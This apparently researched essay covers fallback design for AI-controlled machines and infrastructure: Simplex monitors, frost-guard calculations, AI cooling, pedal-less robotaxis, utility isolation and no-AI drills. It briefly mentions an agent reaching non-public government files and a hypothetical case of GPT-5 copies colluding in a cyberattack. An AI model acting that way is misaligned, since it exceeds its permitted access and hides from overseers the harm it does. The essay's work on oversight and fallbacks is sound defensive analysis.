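Door laws, repair rights and safety ratings mostly depend on someone being there to pull a lever or press a button. Some engineers argue that people are slow and make mistakes when frightened, so the best backup for an AI-controlled machine is often a simpler machine that takes over automatically.

Earlier examples support automatic fallback. Kevin Clouse was awake and sitting next to the manual release in his burning Tesla, but he couldn't find it. If the owners of the unheated house in the repair example had been away for four days, it would have frozen even with a perfect manual button. Small children and people too ill to reach the cellar can't use the button. California's backup power for some exit doors is based on the same reasoning.

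Many engineers would let a simple automatic fallback act first and give people a manual control in case it fails. Others would leave out the manual control, because someone who uses it at the wrong moment can cause harm. American regulators are moving towards this more radical view for driverless cars.

### Planning what to lose

Graceful degradation can happen by luck, as when a lamp's ordinary switch still works after the hub that controlled the lamp fails. Engineers who plan for it begin by ranking the system's functions by importance. In the imagined house, keeping the pipes from freezing comes first, then keeping one room at 18°C, then keeping every room at its chosen temperature, and finally responding to spoken requests.

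Next, the engineers list what each function depends on. Spoken requests need nearly every component from the speaker to the burner. Frost protection should need only a thermometer, a heater and power, so the design is wrong if it also needs the manufacturer's server. The engineers then define the degraded modes, what triggers each one, and how the system returns to normal.

| Mode | Trigger | What the household gets | Way back |
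|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Temperatures chosen by the AI, and spoken requests | Not needed |
| Schedule | No valid command from the AI for 30 minutes | The stored schedule | Ten minutes of valid commands |
| Blind | Room thermometer silent, or stuck on one reading for six hours | The burner runs for 20 minutes in every hour | Somebody replaces the thermometer and presses reset |
| Frost guard | A second thermometer shows the house getting too close to 5°C | A separate heater protects the pipes | Somebody checks the boiler and presses reset |

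The controller must be able to detect every trigger without help from the part that may have failed. The house should not leave Schedule mode as soon as one valid command arrives, because a poor connection could then make it change modes every few minutes. A person has to end the last two modes because whatever triggered them may still be present, much as Seattle's sensor-controlled locks stay open until somebody resets the fire alarm.

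*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) gives this kind of planning a mathematical form, the relaxation lattice. A designer normally writes one specification, and a system that stops meeting it has failed. Herlihy and Wing instead use a family of specifications, each tied to a set of constraints. When stronger constraints hold, the system must meet a stricter specification.

For the house, the two constraints could be that the AI's commands arrive and that the room thermometer works. When both hold, the living room must stay within half a degree of the temperature the AI has chosen, which is between 18 and 22°C. If the commands stop but the thermometer still works, anything from 17 to 23°C is acceptable. If the thermometer fails, the house need only stay above 5°C, whether or not the AI is available. Each looser specification permits everything the stricter one does, plus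 some behaviour that is less desirable but tolerable. An inspector can then test each level separately, and a buyer can find out in advance how much temperature control each failure would remove.

This is difficult in systems with many parts, because twelve components that can each work or fail have 4,096 possible combinations. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* proposes grouping components into subsystems and judging how useful the whole system remains as they fail. Grouping the twelve components into four subsystems that each work or fail would reduce the number of combinations to 16.

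Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2017) point out in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* that designers have traditionally tried to make a program recover until it meets its whole original specification, but that some faults make this impossible. Engineers must then accept a lasting loss and give the program a weaker specification that it can still meet.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

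A missing signal is an easy trigger to detect, but it is much harder to know when to leave Normal mode if the AI control layer is still running and sending plausible commands.

The computer scientist Lui Sha addressed this problem in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture combines two controllers so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other, according to Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised. Engineers first wanted it for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment and for updating control software while it ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). An AI control layer raises much the same problem, because it performs well but nobody can guarantee what it will do.

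Simplex has a complex controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Each cycle works like this:

1. The complex controller, here the AI, proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out every state the system could reach before the next check if it carried out that command.
3. If the simple controller could keep the system safe from all of those states, the monitor lets the command through.
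4. If it could not do so from even one of them, the simple controller takes over.

Sha illustrates the principle with a program that sorts lists. A new sorting program may be fast, but nobody has proved it correct. The system checks each result before using it, and if the result is wrong, it sorts the list again with Bubble Sort, a slow method that is simple enough to verify. Sha notes that the system is then correct with any new sorting component, even a human being. It also has a guaranteed minimum speed, which engineers can raise by replacing Bubble Sort with a faster verified program.

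Simplicity matters because a complicated controller has more ways to fail. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on Sha's, uses the standard formula for the chance that a system works without failure for a time *t*:

R(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

Suppose an AI controller fails on average once in 1,000 hours and a simple one once in 100,000. If those failure rates are constant, the AI has about a 2% chance of getting through a 4,000-hour heating season without failing, and the simple controller has a 96% chance. These rates are invented, but they show why an engineer might accept a simple controller as a backup. The monitor that triggers the fallback must also be reliable, or it becomes a new source of failure.

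The simple controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not do everything the AI does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. In a house, the backup can ignore comfort, prices and the family's habits.

### A house that must stay above 5°C

A computer can throw away a badly sorted list and start again, but it can't take back an hour without heat. In a physical system, the monitor must therefore act while the simple controller still has time to help. If *x* is the current state and *u* is the AI's command, the monitor accepts *u* only if

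f(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *R* for every *w* in *W*.

*W* contains every disturbance the designer has allowed for, such as wind or an open door, and *f* gives the state at the next check. *R* is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe.

Take a house that must stay above 5°C to protect its pipes. Without heat it cools by 0.5°C an hour, about as fast as the house in the repair example would cool when it is 6°C inside and −14°C outside. The monitor reads a thermometer every 15 minutes, and the backup heater takes two hours to start.

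After the monitor calls for the backup heater, the house loses another 1°C before any heat arrives, so *R* contains only temperatures above 6°C. The worst thing the AI can do between two checks is leave the boiler off, which costs 0.125°C. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when the reading falls to

5 + 0.5 × (2 + 0.25) = 6.125°C.

At a reading of 6.2°C, the AI can stay in charge even if it has turned the heating off. The next reading will be 6.075°C, the monitor will switch, and the house will cool to 5.075°C before it starts to warm up. At 6.1°C, the monitor should not wait for another check, because the house would be at 5.975°C when the heater got its signal and at 4.975°C when the heat arrived. The same test applies whether the AI is saving money, has misread a sensor or is under an intruder's control.

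By the same calculation, a faster-starting heater would give the AI more freedom than more frequent checks would. A heater that started in ten minutes would lower the limit to about 5.21°C, while checking every minute instead of every 15 would lower it only to about 6.01°C. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same trade-off in mobile robots, where the monitor can let the complex controller operate only within the limits that engineers can certify for the safe one. The paper's design switches between several safe controllers to suit the conditions, as a house might use an electric heater on one night and a pellet boiler on another. The robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

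A house is unusually easy to monitor because one number describes it. The monitor in a moving vehicle has to consider position, speed and direction, and predict where they could lead in the time available. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes real-time reachability as a basis for this, which means calculating, while a machine is running, the states it could reach. Engineers have to design the switching rule afresh for each system, so a maker can't buy a Simplex monitor and attach it to any product.

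### Automatic fallback in AI-run cooling

Automatic fallback suits large cooling plants because most already have a simple controller that ran them on fixed rules before AI was added. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live trial that Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 with Trane, the maker of the autonomous building controls described earlier. In two commercial buildings, a program that learned by trial and error recommended temperature targets, and the existing controllers worked to meet them. When the program had no safe action, it returned control to the building's ordinary operating sequence. The survey classifies this as evidence from two experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

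More recent research concentrates on data centres, where servers can overheat. One method trains an AI to imitate an existing controller, then corrects its unsafe commands before they reach the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that this method led to far fewer breaches of temperature limits than penalising unsafe choices during training, and still saved substantial power. But the survey also finds that evidence from working data centres lags behind the development of algorithms.

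Several groups are trying to close that gap. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) pairs the AI with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the data centre, and stresses the need to evaluate actions in real time before using them. For liquid cooling, *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes starting with guardrails in simulation, then moving to a small physical test rig. The AI would then run in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where operators would log its decisions and compare them with those of the existing system. After that, it would control a less critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode is an easy way to find bad commands, but it can't test the handover to the fallback because the AI is never in control.

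The best-known early example of automatic fallback is in Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google and DeepMind moved from a program that recommended actions in 2016 to one that controlled cooling directly. Operators had complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system had eight safety mechanisms, and ITOps Times lists automatic failover and two-layer verification among its protections. Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. These savings measure how well the AI worked, but they are no evidence that the fallback would cope with a bad command.

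The operators could also leave AI mode whenever they wanted. Control would then pass to "the on-site rules and heuristics", according to the announcement quoted by 9to5Google. A person could therefore decide when to switch, and a simple automatic system would run the cooling. This seems better than asking someone to run the plant by hand, and it doesn't leave the decision entirely to software.

### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

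A more radical claim, made about driverless cars, is that people are safer without a manual control. Amazon's Zoox robotaxi has four inward-facing seats, so some passengers travel backwards and can't see where they are going. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the argument against a brake pedal in such a vehicle, which is that passengers might press it, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the automated driving system. A sudden stop in fast traffic could also injure people in other cars.

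American rules are still written for vehicles with a driver. The federal brake standard, FMVSS 135, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* reports that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed limiting the brake-control requirements to vehicles with manual driving controls. Under the proposal, a car that either a person or a computer can drive would still need a brake pedal.

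The proposal would remove the driver's control, so a passenger could not stop the car, but it would keep several other protections. Driverless cars would have to stop within the same distance as other cars, measured from the moment the system sends the electronic braking command. Equipment on board would have to control the brakes, so a maker could not rely on a remote computer to send every braking signal. The parking brake would have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing either way. It would still have to stay engaged by mechanical means alone, so that a loss of power or of the network would not release it.

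Passengers would have little left to do. For example, the brake warning light, which now has to be in the driver's view, would have to be visible from every seat. Passengers who saw it could ask to get out but could do nothing about the brakes.

NHTSA has made similar proposals for other equipment. It argues that wipers and defrosters do not meet the same safety need when nobody looks through the windscreen to drive, though makers could still fit them. By early December it had proposed changes to six standards, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), a Chinese news report. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said that final rules would come soon, but the current rules apply until then.

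Makers that don't want to wait can ask for a temporary exemption. Zoox applied in August 2025 for one from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility, wipers, lamps and crash protection. It had to show that complying would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met every standard, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). The exemption also has to be in the public interest. NHTSA had left several earlier petitions undecided for years, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported, but it approved this one on 30 July 2026.

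Zoox may now deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles a year for two years. It can charge fares once it has state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). NHTSA also controls how the vehicles operate by issuing authorisations, which it can widen as the technology matures. American transport unions had told the agency that Zoox should have to follow the national standards.

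Tesla declared that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, complied with the standards instead of asking for an exemption. American carmakers normally certify their own vehicles, but it is disputed whether they can do so for a car that lacks controls the standards specify (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). NHTSA opened an investigation into up to 1,000 Cybercabs. Tesla had until 30 October to reply, and IT之家 had found no further news by 3 December. Meanwhile, Tesla had started carrying passengers in Dallas and planned to do so in Miami.

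The case against giving passengers in self-driving cars a brake pedal is reasonable. Braking safely requires attention to the traffic, and a passenger who has been reading a book cannot judge it well. Some future passengers will never have learned to drive, and others may have lost the skill.

The evidence that automated systems are an adequate replacement is weaker. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that NHTSA had not proposed any performance standard for automated driving systems when it proposed the new brake rule. The agency is now developing one based on traffic scenarios and has run trials at intersections with several companies. In June it withdrew AV STEP, a planned voluntary programme that would have required participants to report and disclose information in return for possible exemptions. It expected few companies to join,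 although the National Safety Council had wanted the programme to be compulsory. The United States may therefore drop the requirement for a brake pedal before it has a standard test of the system that replaces it.

The argument also doesn't extend to every manual control. A passenger doesn't need to understand traffic to open the door of a burning car that has already stopped, and the door standard is not among the eight in the Zoox exemption. A button that made the car stop at the next safe place would avoid most of the danger of a pedal, because the driving system would still determine where to stop. But the button would depend on that system, so it would be an override and not a manual fallback.

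### Wrong models and shared faults

A Simplex monitor can fail to protect a system if its designer's assumptions about that system are wrong. Suppose somebody leaves a window open and the house loses 1°C an hour instead of 0.5°C. The monitor switches at 6.125°C as planned, but the house falls to 4.125°C before the heater delivers any heat. If the reading at the previous check was just above the limit, the house falls to about 3.9°C. The designer could assume a loss of 1°C an hour, but this would raise the limit to 7.25°C and give the AI less freedom on every ordinary night. Even that limit might be too low on a night with both a storm and an open window.

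Other fault-tolerant systems have the same weakness. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, observe that such systems work correctly only under certain assumptions about failures, usually including how many can happen at once. In practice, more sometimes happen, and the system may become completely unavailable. Zhou and colleagues therefore wanted to add graceful degradation to fault tolerance. In the house, this could mean adding a mode below the frost guard, in which an alarm calls a neighbour who knows where the stopcock is and can drain the pipes.

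An automatic fallback may also fail to trigger if its monitor shares parts with the AI. If both read the same thermometer and it sticks at 25°C, both will treat the house as warm while it freezes. A second thermometer helps, but less so if it is the same model and has the same defect. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Redundant copies are also vulnerable to shared faults in machine learning, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which proposes applying the Simplex idea to perception, the part of a system that interprets its sensors. Smoke is a hard case for a backup because it can obscure several sensors at once. Zoox has already had to recall software because of how its vehicles drove in heavy smoke, according to Transport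 Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

A power supply shared by the main system and its backup is easier to find but just as serious a problem. An electric backup heater is useless in a blackout, and so is a gas boiler whose ignition needs mains power. A wood stove would still work, but somebody has to light it. Supporters of manual fallback can make a good argument from this, similar to Geer's, that a person lighting a stove has very few faults in common with a control program.

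Fallback software also spends most of its life unused, so it can contain hidden failures of its own.

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the limits its designer specified. If an AI heats a room to 26°C when the family wanted 22°C, a monitor that guards against frost will allow it. Rules for a front door are harder to write, because it should unlock when a resident comes home but not when the family has just gone to bed, and temperature readings can't distinguish the two cases. A designer can't anticipate everything occupants will want, so a monitor does not replace an override.

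### States with no safe stop

The Simplex rule also assumes that the system starts in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe. If the family comes home to a house at 5.5°C with the boiler off, the monitor can start the heater, but the heater needs two hours, which is too long to keep the house from falling below 5°C.

Some machines have no fallback state that is always safe. A washing machine can safely stop at any time, but a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. Stationary cars can also be a hazard themselves, as robotaxis that stalled in a blackout showed. If an ordinary car is in the way, a firefighter can release the brake and steer while others push. Moving a car without a steering wheel would probably require its operator's help or a tow truck.

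In these cases the backup has to be fail-operational, meaning it must keep doing the difficult job, so it costs more. A simple controller that can brake in a straight line is fairly easy to verify. One that can also find a gap in traffic, cross two lanes and leave the road is harder to verify, because it starts to resemble the complex controller whose failures it is meant to guard against.

Water, gas and electricity networks have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because customers need them to keep running. A single number marks the limit beyond which the backup can't save the house, but the limit for a town's water supply depends on how full the tanks are, which pumps work and how many staff can reach them. The operator therefore can't be confident of a calculated limit that nobody has tested on the real network.

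## The case for proving that utilities can run without AI

A water company can find out whether it depends on AI by switching the AI off and checking whether the taps still run. Supporters of this position want laws or regulators to require utilities to run a similar test, and to judge them by the result rather than how they achieve it. One company may send people out to open valves, while another may return to the fixed rules that ran its pumps before the AI was installed.

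A requirement of this kind would specify the service to be maintained, rather than the means of operation as the Chinese door standard does. It might require a water company to supply 60% of its normal volume at safe quality for 72 hours with all AI off and all outside networks disconnected. Car doors are similar enough for one rule about levers to suit them all, but waterworks vary more, and a single one may combine pumps from the 1960s with controllers from last year. A hand-wheel is also of little use if the only person who knew how to operate it has retired.

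*Cyber Physical Resilience*, a 2024 report by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), proposes national performance goals, or "minimum viable delivery objectives", for services that people rely on daily. For water, the minimum could cover hospitals and drinking but not lawns.

Some organisations already run live tests. On 10 September 2024, Fort McCoy, an army base in Wisconsin, cut its own power for eight hours without warning, according to EIS Council's *Why the World's Leading Organizations Run Black Start Exercises*. The drill shows that a live test is possible, but it would be harder for a town's electricity company, because some of its customers are on home ventilators and it can't order people to put up with an outage as a base commander can.

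### Going back to conventional control

In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology with partners in five other countries. They advise operators to ensure that every process using AI can revert to either traditional automation or manual operation.

Suppose an AI decides when to pump water into a town's water tower, using forecasts of demand and electricity prices. The older controller uses only a level gauge, starting the pumps when the water falls to three metres and stopping them at five. If the AI fails, that controller takes over and the town still has water, but the electricity for pumping costs more. If the gauge has also failed, somebody has to read the level at the tower and start the pumps by hand.

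The agencies also want operators to set thresholds for switching away from AI control, for example when its outputs fall below the required standard of performance or safety. In the town, the threshold could be a tower level of 2.5 metres, provided that the older controller can still refill the tower from that level before the morning peak. The calculation is the same as for the frost monitor in the imagined house, but the numbers are less certain.

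Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and operators can turn it off only if the device allows it. The agencies therefore advise buyers to specify in the contract when AI features can be turned off, and to keep that decision for the operator. Buyers should also ask whether the product can work on site or without constant access to the cloud. A utility ordering 500 controllers can negotiate these terms, but a village waterworks may have little more bargaining power than a householder buying one thermostat.

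The agencies advise limiting how far AI can control equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They prefer designs that send data out of the plant to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant. An AI connected this way can recommend a new pump setting, but an operator has to enter it, so if the AI fails, the plant loses only its advice.

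CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They suggest training people to check its output against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses.

All of this is advice, so each operator can choose its own thresholds and write a fallback into its plans without ever having run it for a day.

### Cutting off outside networks

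Australia's CI Fortify programme (CI stands for critical infrastructure), launched in October 2025, comes closer to requiring a result. Its target is for operators to be able to isolate their vital systems and keep delivering their service for three months. The United States launched its own version in May 2026, and in July ASD's ACSC (2026) and international partners published a joint guide to isolation.

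The guide mainly addresses sabotage. State-backed hackers enter utilities' networks in advance so that they can disrupt services in a crisis, and criminals break in to demand ransoms. The attacks on water utilities in 2026 made sabotage a more pressing concern. Isolating a plant also cuts off any AI that runs outside it, although that is not the purpose.

The operator starts planning by identifying its most important customers, such as military bases and lifeline services, and setting a target for meeting their needs, in megawatts or millions of gallons a day. It then maps every connection to its vital systems, including suppliers' remote access and cloud services, and decides where to disconnect them.

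The hardest part of isolating a control room is probably finding what it depends on from the rest of the company. ASD's ACSC lists login services, shared storage and the signal that keeps computers' clocks in step. If the login server is outside the isolated network, operators may be unable to log in to the computers that run their pumps. The vital network also needs its own physical equipment. Software barriers between networks that share a switch are acceptable only as a stopgap.

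The guide illustrates a graduated plan with a fictitious electricity transmission company. The right-hand column below adds the likely consequences for its staff.

| Step | What the company cuts | What its staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to operational technology for people working remotely | Engineers have to travel to the site |
| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | Engineers have to work at the control system itself |
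| 3 | All links between operational technology and other networks | AI in the cloud or on the office network, and automatic reports |
| 4 | Less important links to other operational technology | Some live data from elsewhere, which they may have to get by telephone |
| 5 | Everything else connected to the vital systems | All outside help that arrives over a network |

An AI that plans power flows from a distant data centre would be unavailable by step 3, but one that runs inside the control system could still be running after all five steps.

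The company should decide in advance what will trigger each step, and keep a paper copy of the plan. It should also periodically test the isolation of all its vital systems, because a test of one system may miss its dependence on another.

Isolation creates its own risks, which presumably grow each week. Security updates stop arriving, outside experts can see less of what is happening, and staff carry data in on memory sticks that may be infected. Isolation also conflicts with plans to defend utilities with AI. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The group argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of American AI security policy, and it also wants operators to use AI to defend their control systems. If that defence runs in the cloud, the company loses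 it at step 3, possibly while already under attack.

CI Fortify is not binding. The joint guide often uses the word "must", but no company breaks the law merely by ignoring it.

### A 72-hour test without AI

*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a test for any institution: "could this institution run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week?" The essay works out what a good answer would involve for one unit of a petrochemical plant.

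Several things could trigger the fallback. The AI's inputs may have failed, its changes may have made the plant oscillate, or pressure or temperature may be approaching the point at which the safety systems would shut the unit down. An operator may also suspect a problem because the AI's recommendation conflicts with the gauges. This suspicion is an important trigger because a plausible but wrong command sets off no alarm. In all these cases, the AI is switched off or limited to giving advice.

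Someone must also have the authority to switch to manual operation. Under the proposal, the operator at the console may declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off, perhaps 24 to 72 hours, and whether to shut the unit down. Security staff investigate the AI but cannot veto an urgent safety decision. The operator's permission should be in writing, because an operator who expects to be blamed for lost production may wait too long.

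The plant would then measure how long it takes to reach safe manual control. One possible target is to have the unit stable within its prescribed limits, without AI, in 30 minutes. The plant would also measure such things as the error rate without AI and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill.

Before the AI returns to service, engineers have to find the root cause of the failure, check the data and the model, and get formal approval for the change. The AI then only makes recommendations, while people continue to run the unit and compare their own decisions with them. Managers watch whether staff can still disagree with the AI when it is wrong. This takes longer than restarting the AI at once, but it gives staff practice they would not otherwise get.

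The essay illustrates this with an exercise on a distillation column that an AI has helped to run for three years. When the AI starts pushing the column too hard, the operators switch it off. The dashboard that summarised the safety margins disappears and the alarm list fills up. One junior operator realises that they have never run the column without the AI outside training slides. The participants had expected to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes considerably longer.

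This exercise is hypothetical, and the delay in it is the essay's assumption. The essay acknowledges that no sector-wide study has measured such a loss of skill in petrochemicals. It also reports that AI in documented plants mostly runs on top of older controls. In one field test, by Yokogawa and JSR, an AI controlled a chemical unit for 35 days while separate safety systems stayed in place.

If people can't stabilise the column at a chemical plant, the safety systems can bring it to a safe state in seconds or tens of seconds, and the company loses some product. But a waterworks that shuts down safely still fails to supply the town. A 72-hour test for utilities would therefore need to set a minimum level of service, like the delivery targets in CI Fortify, as well as limits on pressure and temperature.

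A rule requiring utilities to prove they can run without AI would also need a definition of AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC concentrate on machine learning and language models, but note that engineers have used machine learning and statistical models in infrastructure for many years. If the definition includes a demand forecast from 2010, the utility has to practise without a tool that may never have caused trouble. If such forecasts are exempt, a supplier can avoid the rule by describing its new product as a forecast. A regulator could avoid much of this argument by agreeing with each utility on a list of systems to switch off.

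*Idea*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a less demanding rule, under which regulators would make AI providers prepare and test a quick switch to a weaker but more reliable model, or to software without AI. In its example, a provider learns that copies of GPT-5 may be colluding in a cyberattack and moves customers who use it for security monitoring to GPT-4, while human experts watch more closely. The proposal came from about 15 hours of work and was offered with little confidence. Such a switch may suit work that people could not take over at the same speed, such as checking millions of card payments for fraud. But both models reach the customer through the same provider and the same cable, so a utility that relied on this switch could fail a test with all AI off.

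### What the three time targets would measure

Together, the proposals contain three lengths of time, and each would measure something different.

| Target | What is off | What a pass would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes to safe manual control | AI | The people on duty can take over quickly | Whether the next shift can carry on |
| 72 hours without AI | AI | Several shifts can run the service with ordinary controls | Dependence on outside networks and on supplies that last more than three days |
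| Three months in isolation | All outside networks | The organisation can staff, maintain and supply itself | Dependence on AI that runs on site |

A utility that meets a longer target may still fail a shorter one. A waterworks with an AI computer in its own control room might get through three months of isolation without anyone operating the pumps by hand. Another company might pass the 72-hour test only because its supplier's engineers guided its staff remotely from abroad. Testing with both AI and outside networks off, as required at the beginning of this section, would reveal both weaknesses.

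Running without automatic controls is much harder to staff for three months than for three days. Suppose a company has ten pumping stations that normally run unattended, and each needs one person round the clock when the automatic controls are off. For 72 hours, two people working 12-hour shifts can cover a station, so the company needs 20. But those shifts add up to 84 hours a week, which nobody can work for three months. At 40 hours a week, covering all 168 hours takes 4.2 people per station, or 42 in total, with no allowance for illness. The company might find 20 people by cancelling leave, but it has to train and pay the other 22 in advance.

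Those people may become harder to find. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that training and careers could collapse if employers or governments assume that permanent automation is close. A country could then lack people for essential work, so Price proposes keeping a reserve of them.

The right length depends on the type of failure. Three days would cover many faulty updates and cloud outages, although the essay does not explain the choice of 72 hours over 48. An attack by a hostile state could last longer. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, warns in *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025) that the effects of attacks on several connected services could last for weeks, and tells operators to train staff for manual or disconnected work.

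To prove that it can run in isolation for three months, a utility would probably isolate itself for only a few days, then show its regulator the staff rosters, fuel contracts and chemical stocks for the rest. The regulator would have to check these carefully, because ASD's ACSC expects operators to compete for fuel, chemicals and suppliers' help in a crisis, and two neighbouring companies may be relying on the same tanker.

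### New York's first step

New York regulators have started with a much smaller demand. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison and National Grid, to report every use of AI in their operations. *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, quotes the order. The reports had to describe each AI system, its purpose and its level of human oversight. A second filing had to disclose how the company governs its AI, including testing before deployment and "override capabilities". Both were due on 16 November unless the commission's secretary granted more time.

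The companies must describe their overrides but do not have to demonstrate them. The commission will compare their disclosures with their legal duty to provide safe and reliable service, and that duty could give the commission grounds to ask for tests later. Dennis Dibari, who presented the order for the commission's staff, called the inventory "step zero". The chair, Rory Christian, said that utilities would report twice a year, although the order requires only the two filings.

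Utilities increasingly use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers, according to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026). None of these uses requires AI to operate a valve, so a company that uses AI only in these ways could probably pass a 72-hour test today. That could be a reason to skip the test, but it is also a reason to run one soon, because the result would give the company a baseline for measuring the growing dependency that worries regulators, as reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026).

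Ampyx Cyber points out that an inventory goes out of date quickly, because suppliers can change an AI system after the company has reported it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government website, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice. A utility will usually see less of a supplier's agent than the developer does. A live test can reveal a dependence that nobody wrote down, because staff notice when a system they rely on is gone. Utilities still need an inventory as well as a test, because they can't switch off an AI system that they don't know they have.

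Arizona is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, a member of its utility commission opened an inquiry into how utilities use AI, including in storm response and plant operations, and scheduled an October workshop with four utilities.

### Cost and timing

The most obvious objection is cost. A separate network for vital systems needs new cables, switches and servers, and in most years the company will get nothing visible in return. ASD's ACSC accepts that isolation takes time and money, but says each step towards it makes a company harder to attack. It also accepts that complete physical isolation may be impractical for companies with many scattered sites or services that depend on the internet. These companies can use dedicated fibres where possible, encrypt what travels over other companies' lines, and prepare to rebuild their systems quickly.

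That reply is less useful to a waterworks with four employees. For operators with little money for security, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* suggests that the best advice may be to hold a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which staff work by hand. The drill mainly takes a day of staff time, and any equipment that staff didn't miss could stay disconnected.

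The forum essay does not estimate costs. A reader asked for a cost-benefit analysis of one additional drill and was told that it would probably vary a lot by sector. As an invented example, suppose that a 72-hour drill costs a water company with 50,000 customers $200,000, mostly in overtime, and that a three-day loss of water does $100 of harm per customer per day, or $15 million. A yearly drill pays for itself if it cuts the annual chance of such a loss by 1.3 percentage points, which would be hard to achieve at a company that rarely has one. A one-day drill costing $20,000 would have to cut the chance by only 0.13 points, so there is a good case for short drills in most years and long ones occasionally.

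Switching the AI off for three days, or 0.8% of a year, loses little of the energy savings. If AI saves 15% of a plant's energy, as it did at the Amazon warehouses, the lost savings are about 0.12% of the plant's yearly energy use.

A more serious objection is that the test could cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. Operators can reduce this danger by starting in a simulator, choosing a mild week and cutting connections one step at a time, but each precaution makes the test easier than a real failure in a heatwave. If staff know the date, managers can bring in their best people for the day. A drill without notice, like Fort McCoy's, is more realistic but more dangerous. Supporters can fairly answer that a company that can't safely run the test in a mild week, with engineers standing by, already has a problem its customers should know about.

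In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment research institute, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) want federal and state governments and companies to put safeguards in place now, before AI becomes so embedded in infrastructure that changing course is prohibitively expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper also predicts that AI will displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene.

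Pendleton and colleagues add that AI itself depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. After a long blackout, the AI that a grid operator uses to plan the restart could be unavailable because its data centre has no power.

Their argument about timing resembles Geer's about old manual equipment, and is strongest when applied to staff. A company that introduced AI last year still employs people who used to schedule the pumps themselves, and they can run the first drill from memory and write down what they did. In 15 years most of them will have retired, and the company would have to pay somebody to work out the procedure again.

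## Whether failures are worse where the fallback was removed

In July 2026, hackers disrupted automatic controls in dozens of American towns. In the Minnesota towns whose names became public, water kept reaching homes while staff checked or operated the equipment in person. Nine months earlier, an outage at Amazon's cloud business had left some people unable to cool or flatten their beds, because even the buttons on the beds needed the internet. This contrast suggests that a failure does more harm where nobody can take over by hand, but four other cases make the pattern less clear.

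| Case | What failed | What people could still do by hand | How long it lasted | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Sleep beds, October 2025 | Amazon's cloud | Unplug the bed | About 15 hours | Owners lost sleep |
| Minnesota water systems, July 2026 | Controllers and their communications | Visit sites and run pumps | About two hours at Braham, nearly two days at Plymouth | Braham's residents had to save water |
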